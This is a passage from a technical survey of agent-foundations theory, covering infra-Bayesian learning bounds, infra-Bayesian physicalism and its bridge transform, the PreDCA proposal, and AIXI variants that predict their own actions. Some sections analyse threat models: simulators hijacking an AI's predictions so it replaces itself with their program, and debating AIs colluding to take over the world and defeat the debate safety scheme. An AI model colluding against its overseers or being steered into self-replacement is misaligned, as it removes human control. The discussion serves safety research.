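The learner must then choose actions that either earn high reward or help it tell the models apart. Appel and Kosoy define the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much regret per round the learner risks on models that closely resemble its current beliefs. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the resemblance gets closer, and prediction errors grow slowly enough, the average regret per round goes to zero.

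They apply this to tasks that restart after every $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most proportional to $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound was $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, although it assumed less about the size of the rewards. Over a million episodes, the part that depends on $T$ is 1,000 in the new bound and 10,000 in the old one. The old bound can be lower when there are few episodes and many states. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, which is a serious gap in a theory meant for agents with limited computing power.

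### Which problems are tractable

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, address that gap for one class of problems. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among options, or arms, where earlier choices don't change the situation. In their version, the arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis states linear equations that link the chosen arm to the average outcome. These equations may leave much of the outcome undetermined. They must also allow averages inside the outcome ball, not just on its edge, because otherwise a tiny error in the equations could greatly change the worst case.

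Their learner runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. It works as follows:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found possible so far.
2. It gives each arm a worst-case score, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, and picks the arm with the highest score.
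3. It plays that arm until the average outcome gives strong enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small.
4. It enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

The ellipsoid grows so much each time that about $\log T$ enlargements are enough, and total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. No learner could do much better, since ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of that order. According to the paper, its authors first proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$ mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$.

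Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm. Two examples are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the arms form a polytope with many faces. In these cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

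### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It covers problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states. As a check, they gave the agent a single measure, and its behaviour matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four bandit problems.

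In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, a two-armed bandit has one arm that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change arbitrarily every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round. At worst it forgoes 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. A Bayesian that is certain the first arm is better can forgo 0.5 a round. This Bayesian is a weak comparison, because one with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

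They also ran Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and an imperfect predictor. The agent took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate, which is optimal. However, the programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test does not show that an agent could discover a predictor through experience.

The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to that too. One kind of Bayesian agent always takes the action that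 looks best. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acting as if that hypothesis were true.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
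| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better than Bayesians whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent almost never tries the better arm, so it gathers hardly any evidence that the arm is safe.

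### The charge of excess caution

The small bet shows the same tendency. If the ticket cost 31 cents, buying it would lose 1 cent on average in the worst case and gain 14 cents in the best, and the agent would still refuse.

Kosoy answers the general charge by saying that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and still weighs the hypotheses against each other. The trap experiment shows how much this distinction matters. The scores fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm, which gives that arm an average reward of $0.7-10=-9.3$ in the risky world. If the agent gave the risky world an ordinary prior weight $w$, the trapped arm would be worth $0.7-10w$, against 0.3 for the other, and the agent would choose the trapped arm whenever $w$ was below 4%. The agent is therefore too cautious in safe worlds because the experimenters chose to treat the risk as Knightian.

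Adding more specific hypotheses also makes the agent less cautious. In the first bandit test, the agent had only one hypothesis, so it could not learn to prefer the first arm however well that arm paid. Suppose it also considered the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.6. If that hypothesis were true, a learner with low regret would have to average about 0.6 or more in the long run, so it couldn't stay with the second arm if that arm paid only 0.4.

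These replies don't show that maximin is the right rule for every purpose. Kosoy defends it because it provides a guarantee, which is a good reason to use it if you need one but a weaker reason if you want good results on average. Maximin also doesn't remove the danger of irreversible mistakes. Kosoy told Filan that guarantees in learning theory usually assume an agent can't do itself permanent harm, an assumption that fails for embedded agents.

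### Realizability one level up

The regret bounds still require the learner's class to contain a true model. Kosoy and Pathak openly acknowledge this, adding that the true hypothesis only partly specifies the environment. A critic can fairly object that this is still a realizability condition, now applied to credal sets.

The new condition is much easier to satisfy. The set of all distributions is true of every world, though it guarantees nothing useful. Hypotheses between this set and a complete description can allow for error. Suppose an occasional even bit in the earlier sequence is 1. The hypothesis that all even bits are 0 is then false, but it may still be true that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before. An agent that relies on this weaker hypothesis still averages at least 98 cents on each $1 bet. Appel and Kosoy use the same idea in a proof when they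 cover an infinite class with finitely many models and widen each one slightly to include its neighbours.

The agent therefore needs a hypothesis loose enough to be true but tight enough to be useful, and the theory doesn't supply one. Kosoy's view that embedded agency is closely related to non-realizability depends partly on whether such hypotheses exist for a world that contains the agent. Given the hardness results, it also depends on whether the agent can plan with them.

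## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: finding the agent inside a physical hypothesis

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes infra-Bayesianism's fixed channels for observations and actions. A hypothesis in this theory describes the universe as a physicist might, without marking any part of it as the agent. The agent knows its own source code and works out where, if anywhere, the universe runs that code.

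### Complaints against dualistic agents

A dualistic agent, which Kosoy and Appel call "Cartesian", needs hypotheses that predict its observations. The laws of physics alone don't do this, because they describe particles and fields, while the agent sees camera pixels. The agent must add a *bridge rule*, which locates its observations and actions in the physical world. Kosoy told Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that physical laws may be simple and elegant but the bridge rule is "something monstrous".

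An agent that weighs hypotheses by simplicity, as AIXI does, assigns a lower prior probability to a hypothesis that needs a long bridge rule. Pointing to a clump of dust takes about as many bits as pointing to a robot, so the agent initially considers itself about equally likely to be either.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a long rule can set back an agent that learns by acting far more than the rule's length in bits suggests. A reasoner like AIXI learns a thousand-bit rule after about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions, which might be tolerable. But an agent that has to guess a 20-bit password and learns only whether each guess is right may need about a million attempts.

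Bridge rules also distort what counts as a simple hypothesis. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. "All pixels black" is a short description of the agent's observations, so this hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would find it absurd, because a physical law that mentioned one particular camera would be extremely complicated.

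A dualistic agent also can't learn from its own origins. People believe the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But a dualistic agent takes its own existence for granted, so a theory gains no support from explaining it.

The most alarming complaint concerns simulations, and builds on an argument by Paul Christiano.

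1. Intelligent beings in some other universe, with simple laws, want to influence ours. They know that people here are building a powerful AI.
2. They simulate what the AI would see, and write the result somewhere easy to describe, such as in the spins of certain particles.
3. The AI compares two explanations of its observations. Our universe requires a long bridge rule to a camera, while the simulators' universe requires only a short one.
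4. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the AI favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.
5. The simulators now control what the AI predicts. At a moment of their choosing, they make it expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something terrible if it doesn't.

The AI will discover the prediction was false only after it has replaced itself. The attack also works on an AI that only makes forecasts, as long as people act on them in ways they can't undo.

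Kosoy told Filan that toy versions of self-improvement, and of games between agents that can read each other's code, don't need physicalism. It matters for deciding which hypotheses an agent should find plausible to begin with.

### Beliefs about physics and computation together

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the *computational universe* $y$, which lists the output of every program under consideration, and the physical state $x$, which may describe the whole history of the universe. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give eight possible computational universes. Only one is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. The list also includes an output for each program that never finishes, which is harmless because nothing in the physical world can contradict it.

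Let $\Gamma$ be the set of computational universes and $\Phi$ the set of physical states. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a convex set of joint distributions over $\Gamma\times\Phi$, much like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism, except that the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than one. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis may describe atoms and another quantum fields.

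The two parts of the belief are usually linked. Someone who runs a program on a working computer may not know what it will output, but knows that the number on the screen will match the output. These links allow the theory to determine which programs the universe runs.

### The bridge transform

According to Kosoy and Appel, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output had been different. The *bridge transform* formalizes this idea by adding a third component to each possibility, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program.

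*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 account of the theory that includes new mathematics by Kosoy, uses the example of $7\times9$. If some members of $\alpha$ give 16 as the answer and others give 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

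The transform of $\Theta$ contains every belief $\theta$ about the triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ that passes this test:

1. Wherever $\theta$ gives positive probability, $y$ must belong to $\alpha$. The physical facts can't rule out the correct outputs.
2. Pick any rule $s$ that replaces one computational universe with another. Change every $y$ to $s(y)$, and leave $\alpha$ and $x$ as they are.
3. Discard any probability for which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, since the physical facts rule out those outputs.
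4. Ignore $\alpha$ and look at the remaining belief about outputs and physical states. It must be one that $\Theta$ allows.
5. Repeat this for every possible rule $s$.

In symbols, the belief that remains after step 4 is

$$\theta^s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\ \sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x),$$

and the test requires $\theta^s\in\Theta$ for every $s$. The reasoning behind it is that if the physical world has no record of an output, changing the output should leave a picture that is still possible.

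The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp, which is on or off. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output but knows how the lamp depends on it.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose a belief gives probability $u_{on}$ to the program not being run and the lamp being on, and $u_{off}$ to the program not being run and the lamp being off. When the program isn't run, $\alpha$ contains both outputs, so step 3 discards none of this probability.

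1. Change every output to 0. The hypothesis now allows at most 0.7 for the lamp being on and 0.3 for it being off, so $u_{on}\le0.7$ and $u_{off}\le0.3$.
2. Change every output to 1 instead. By the same reasoning, $u_{on}\le0.4$ and $u_{off}\le0.6$.
3. Both pairs of limits apply, so $u_{on}\le0.4$ and $u_{off}\le0.3$. The probability that the program is not run is at most 0.7.

The general rule uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.3$, so the cap is $1-0.3=0.7$. In one belief that reaches the cap, the lamp ignores the program with probability 0.7 and displays its output exactly with probability 0.3, on for 0 and off for 1. The universe might never run the program if the two distributions were identical, but would certainly run it if they had no outcome in common.

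Ordinary probabilities would not work here. Suppose the agent gave each output a probability of one half, and the lamp did not depend on the program at all. If any belief whose probabilities add up to one gives some probability to "output 0, not run", changing that 0 to a 1 raises the probability of output 1 above one half, which is inconsistent with the hypothesis. So the program would count as running even though nothing depends on it. The transform can meaningfully test whether the universe runs a program only if there is Knightian uncertainty about that program.

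The set $\alpha$ can also record partial facts. If the lamp shows only that two programs have the same output, $\alpha$ contains the cases 00 and 11. The physical world then contains the fact that the outputs match, but not what either output is.

The result may also be less objective than physicalism is supposed to be. If a hypothesis states a mathematical fact with certainty, the transform always treats that fact as physically recorded, so what counts as recorded seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it learns the fact, the world contains a record of it. They left a formal treatment for later.

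### Finding the agent and its choices

The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. If the universe runs this program on a history $h$, the agent exists and experiences $h$. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent compares two suppositions. In one, its code responds to the red room by raising its left hand, and in the other, its code responds by raising its right. If the physical world would differ between the two, the code runs on that input somewhere, and the hypothesis predicts the experience.

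This replaces the bridge rule. The agent's own code is enough to locate it, so it doesn't need a long description of where its camera is. The towel hypothesis loses its advantage because it would have to describe the camera in physical terms. The agent can also learn from its origins, because some hypotheses may contain no copy of it, and those that probably contain one have more influence on its choices.

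In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies of an agent doesn't matter. She defends this with cases. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI, but it's less clear how many copies there are if the servers are side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors. Thicker wires presumably don't add copies. In the theory, the universe either runs the agent's code on a given history or does not. It may run the code on two different histories, such as one with a red room and one with a green room, and both experiences then occur.

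To evaluate a policy, the agent assumes that its code produces the actions the policy prescribes. It then calculates the worst case among the beliefs consistent with this assumption. The assumption applies wherever the code runs, including inside a predictor that simulates the agent.

This requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own behaviour. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem were already certain that it would take the $5. No belief would then have positive probability under the supposition that it takes the $10, and such a contradiction counts in the theory as the best possible outcome, like Nirvana. The agent would therefore take the $10, much as it would under Nesov's rule of "playing chicken". An agent with proper uncertainty about its action doesn't need this trick, but the hypothesis must still specify how the payoff depends on the output.

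A further restriction concerns memory. Someone could run the agent's code with memories of events that never happened. If the agent had to take responsibility for its choices in such cases, it could never trust its memory, and so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore count a history as a real memory only if two conditions hold:

- The universe also ran the code at every earlier point in the history, and the remembered actions are the ones the code actually chose.
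- Any computer the agent used along the way gave correct answers.

The policy prescribes actions only for these histories. The formalism treats what the code does with planted memories as an external event. Ordinary sleep is not a problem, because the sequence of actions and observations continues where it left off.

### Caring about computations

The agent's goals take the form of a loss function $L(y,\alpha)$, which depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe runs. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

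$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_\theta\big[L(y,\alpha)\big],\qquad \theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\text{ and consistent with }\pi$$

An agent with several hypotheses transforms each one separately, drops the physical states and averages the results by prior weight. Because the loss doesn't depend on $\Phi$, a change of physical theory doesn't change what the agent's goal refers to. This avoids an ontological crisis and makes it easy to define when two agents have the same goal.

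A dualistic agent's reward usually depends on what it observes, but a physicalist agent can care about a person it will never meet, if it counts that person's mind as a computation. A selfish agent cares about its own code, for example whether the universe runs it on an input that describes a warm bath and good food. An agent that wants diamonds needs a model of physics in which diamonds are defined. It then wants the universe to run the computations that make up a history of that model with many diamonds. Kosoy and Appel work this out in more detail for patterns in the Game of Life, but leave open what to do when the model of physics is random.

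The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a perfect simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss can't really distinguish between them. Anyone who thinks a simulated diamond is no substitute for a real one will reject the theory for this reason.

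### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can limit the probability that a program is *not* run, but not the probability that it is run. So in the lamp example, the belief that the program always runs also passes the test. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that any description of the world may turn out to be a rough summary of a more detailed one, and the details may contain further computations. For example, physicists might one day find something inside quarks that runs the program.

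Suppose an agent that plans for the worst loses 1 if the program in the lamp example is not run and 0 if it is. Its worst-case loss is 0.7, which it could reduce by making the lamp depend more strongly on the program. If it instead loses 1 if the program is run and 0 if it is not, its worst-case loss is 1 whatever it does to the lamp. The program could still be running somewhere, so the agent has no reason to try to stop it.

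The only preferences that make a difference to such an agent therefore satisfy the *monotonicity principle*:

$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\ \Longrightarrow\ L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha')$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means the physical world determines more facts about programs, so for given outputs, running more programs can never make things worse. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, even if it is full of suffering. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy is never bad. In Kosoy and Appel's formula for selfish agents, if the universe runs the agent through one life with a loss of 2 and another with a loss of 8, the total loss is 2, because only the copy with the lowest loss counts. If the agent's only life is cut short, its loss is that of the worst way the life could have continued.

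People don't seem to have preferences like these, since they can easily imagine a world that is worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly in order of how plausible they found them:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. A separate theory might be needed for dualistic agents that live in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an added account of which copy's experiences a person should expect.
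2. The formalism is wrong. One cheap repair would keep only the beliefs in which as little as possible is running. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, because the result would no longer behave well when a hypothesis became more detailed.
3. No agent has experienced its own death before, so it can't be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to a bad life may in fact expect some kind of afterlife.
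4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third response explains suicide as the result of a belief that many people who consider it would deny having. Accepting the fourth would mean giving up a firm moral conviction for mathematical convenience. Researchers have since developed only the second into new mathematics.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would usually do nearly what the user wanted. It would choose wrongly between a terrible future and no future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. They noted a more worrying case, in which an AI serves several users by creating a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob, and the AI would not count these against that world.

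The critique *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* illustrates the objection with an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it assumes that quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture. If each further copy of a bad experience adds little harm, torturing the person makes almost no difference. The agent doesn't assume that quarks also contain ice cream, because that would be good news, so the child's ice cream still adds value and the agent accepts the trade.

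The critique concludes that infra-Bayesianism itself is at fault, not only physicalism. Kosoy replied that the argument also needs Knightian uncertainty wide enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when they become more detailed. She conjectured that this matters for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary. Her reply answers the critique for the 2020 theory, where a hypothesis can exclude the hidden torture, but not for the 2021 theory.

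### PreDCA

Monotonicity also rules out some familiar ways to control AI systems. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and one wins only if the other loses. If a loss function and its negative must both be monotonic, neither can depend on which programs run once the programs' outputs are fixed, so two physicalist agents can't have strictly opposed goals about which programs run. Kosoy pointed out that the debaters would do better to cooperate, take over the world, and run each debater's code on the input "I won the debate". She concluded that adding physicalism to most safety schemes would be counterproductive, and proposed a scheme designed for physicalist agents.

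This scheme is called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs and which of them are agents. It looks for *precursors*, the agents whose choices could have prevented the AI from existing. It classifies them to pick out the people it should serve, and acts on those people's goals.

To recognise an agent, the AI needs a measure of how well a program pursues a goal. Kosoy and Appel had defined one by comparing the program's policy $G^*$ with policies $\pi$ drawn at random from a fixed distribution:

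$$g=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi}\big[\mathcal L(\pi)\le\mathcal L(G^*)\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the program scores 10 bits. This score resembles Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, but it ranks policies instead of outcomes. To infer what a person wants, the AI looks for a simple goal on which the person scores highly.

One reader noted that this could fail because any brain gets a perfect score on the goal "act exactly as this particular brain would act". The goal takes many bits to state, but if the person makes enough choices over a lifetime, the score could outweigh the penalty for those bits. The AI would then conclude that the person's only goal is to behave as they already do. Whether this happens depends on how the random policies are drawn, since a distribution that favours simple policies would reduce the brain's score.

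### What was unproved, and what came later

The proofs from 2021 mostly concern the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel showed, for example, that it preserves the original belief about outputs and physical states, and that a more specific hypothesis never creates new possibilities. They also showed that physicalism agrees with the earlier theory when the world has a fixed boundary around the agent, as long as nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't occur.

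That condition excludes several standard problems with predictors. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the predictor may run the agent's code to see what it would do. A selfish physicalist counts this simulation as one of its own experiences, so the two theories can disagree. Kosoy and Appel called this an artefact and hoped to avoid it with goals that aren't selfish.

The theory had no bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns. Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be provable. If an agent loses almost nothing by running an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The definition of a real memory was tentative because it is meant to make such results possible, and they had not yet been proved. The theory also covered only finite sets and had no explicit simplicity prior.

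The defence against simulators was incomplete as well. Physicalism removes the penalty that made the simulators' hypothesis overwhelmingly likely, but the agent may still give it some weight. Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them favours its own point of view. This would prevent an AI from becoming convinced that it was in a simulation while its users reasonably disagreed. She also noted that a dualistic agent might discover physicalism if it can experiment with a computer. AIXI can't, because it is uncomputable and has no finite source code to search for.

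*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later applied the theory to quantum mechanics, where physicists disagree about what a measurement does to the observer. It models an agent as a policy and a memory tape inside a quantum system. The agent's hypothesis gives each measurable quantity its usual probabilities and assumes nothing about how different quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent exist, each with its own record of observations. Kosoy told Filan that an early version normally gives a single world without parallel branches, with the drawback that it allows nonlocal influences.

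The 2025 account removes the monotonicity principle. Its *conservative* bridge transform starts from the beliefs in which as little computation as possible is running, much like the simple repair from 2021, and adds only what the swapping test requires. In the lamp example, every remaining belief whose probabilities add up to one assigns a probability of exactly 0.7 to the program not being run. An agent can now have a reason to prevent a computation, for instance by predicting roughly how a suffering mind would respond instead of simulating that mind in detail.

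The repair has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw. Learning more can produce a possibility that a vaguer hypothesis had ruled out. This happens, for example, with one program that has two possible outputs, in a world with only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform yields the confident conclusion that the program is not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform yields the conclusion that the program is running.

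Kosoy still thinks the old principle reflects a real limit on learning, because an agent can discover that a program is running but can never be confident that it isn't. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents, in which they learn facts about computable mathematics. The regret bounds that would justify the theory's central definitions are still missing.

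## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

Infra-Bayesian physicalism drops AIXI's fixed channels between agent and world. A more conservative programme keeps the channels and most of AIXI's mathematics, but changes what the agent predicts. AIXI predicts its *percepts* (observations and rewards) and treats its actions as free inputs. The newer variants also predict their own actions, so the agent must learn about itself as well as its environment. Hutter, who devised AIXI, co-authored much of this work.

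These variants are attractive because a strong guarantee for Bayesian predictors might carry over to them. If a predictor's prior gives the true process some weight, its forecasts of the entire future almost certainly converge to those of someone who knows that process, even if the world keeps changing or contains other agents that are learning. Game theorists call this condition on the prior a *grain of truth*. It is a form of realizability, and for an embedded agent the true process includes the agent itself.

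### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about its equals

AIXI can't appear inside any environment it considers, so a world that contains a second AIXI matches none of the first one's hypotheses.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe what happens when two players each have a list of strategies the other might use:

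1. Player 1 works out the best response to its list, and this response is not on player 2's list.
2. Player 2 adds it, which changes player 2's predictions and therefore player 2's best response.
3. The new response may be missing from player 1's list. Adding it changes player 1's best response, and so on.

The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

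### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Answering questions about machines that use an oracle normally requires a stronger oracle, which leads to an endless hierarchy. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it answers questions about machines that use the same oracle.

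Each question names a machine $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always finishes and outputs 1 with probability $q$, the oracle must say "yes" with probability

$$\tau(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q>p\\ 0 & \text{if } q<p\\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } q=p\end{cases}$$

The last line prevents paradoxes like the one that arises when a machine checks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.7, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies.

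1. If the oracle always says "yes", the machine always outputs 0. Its probability of outputting 1 is zero, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always says "no", the machine always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle says "yes" 30% of the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly 70% of the time. The probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may randomise, and everything is consistent.

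Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once. If a machine may run forever, the oracle can divide the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if $q$ were any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5.

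Reflective AIXI uses machines with such an oracle as its hypotheses. These machines can carry out reflective AIXI's calculations, so the agent and others of its kind belong to its hypothesis class. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein developed this solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They also showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have settled. AIXI itself isn't even limit-computable unless it accepts slightly suboptimal actions.

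### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI can appear in its own hypotheses, but it has no separate beliefs about what it will do. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and afterwards behaved as it predicts it will. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

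Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, but its effective horizon can grow. Once the agent has learned that it plans this way, its predictions of its future behaviour include that planning, so adding one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

One assumption, that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers, can be met with reflective oracles. Another is more troublesome, because an agent can't learn how it would behave in situations it avoids. Suppose it can stay where it is for a reward of 0.3, or enter a room where pressing a button pays 1 and anything else pays 0. Once inside, it would press the button. But if its self-model gives this only a 20% chance, it values entering at 0.2, so it stays outside and never learns that it would have pressed the button. Planning two steps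 ahead would solve this case, but the same problem would arise in a task that needs more correct actions in a row.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the problem can arise with the simplicity prior that AIXI uses. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a version of the prior for which the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. This refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the assumption holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. The agent does converge if it plans further ahead as time passes.

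Self-AIXI also learns about itself and its environment separately. It treats its actions as evidence only about its policy, so if the environment contains a copy of the agent, Self-AIXI can't use what it knows about itself to predict the copy.

### Joint AIXI and the copied action

The most direct fix is to treat the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence and predict it with a single universal distribution. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent *joint AIXI* and note that people usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

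Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the next action and $e$ the next percept. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ has a prior weight $w_i$, and the combined prediction is

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}\;\nu_i(e\mid ha)$$

The fraction is the weight of hypothesis $i$ after the agent has seen the history and its own action. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. The agent's choice therefore counts as evidence about its environment, which makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist.

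Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. As the sequence gets longer, the probability it assigns to all the rewards so far, given the actions, shrinks to zero, but the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to them never falls below its prior weight for this environment.

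The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter justify this by arguing that joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class and are hard to analyze. But the damaging sequence must be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. For example, an agent that always chose 1 in this environment would get the highest possible reward, and the predictor would easily learn that sequence because it is computable. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that they don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well when it picks its own actions.

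*Normalisation* removes the failure. The universal distribution assigns some probability to the sequence ending, and normalisation divides this probability among the possible next symbols in proportion to the probabilities they already have. If the distribution gives 0.60 to a reward of 1, 0.01 to a reward of 0 and 0.39 to no further symbol, the normalised probability of a reward of 1 is $0.60/0.61\approx0.98$. With normalisation, the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's model class, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the interaction never ends.

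Together, the two results imply that the original predictor fails because it repeatedly gives substantial probability to the history being about to stop. It can't keep giving substantial probability to the wrong reward, since normalisation is enough to fix the copying case.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness but leave the question open. They also describe a mixture in which each hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. It gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does, up to a constant factor, so it can't fail on the copying environment.

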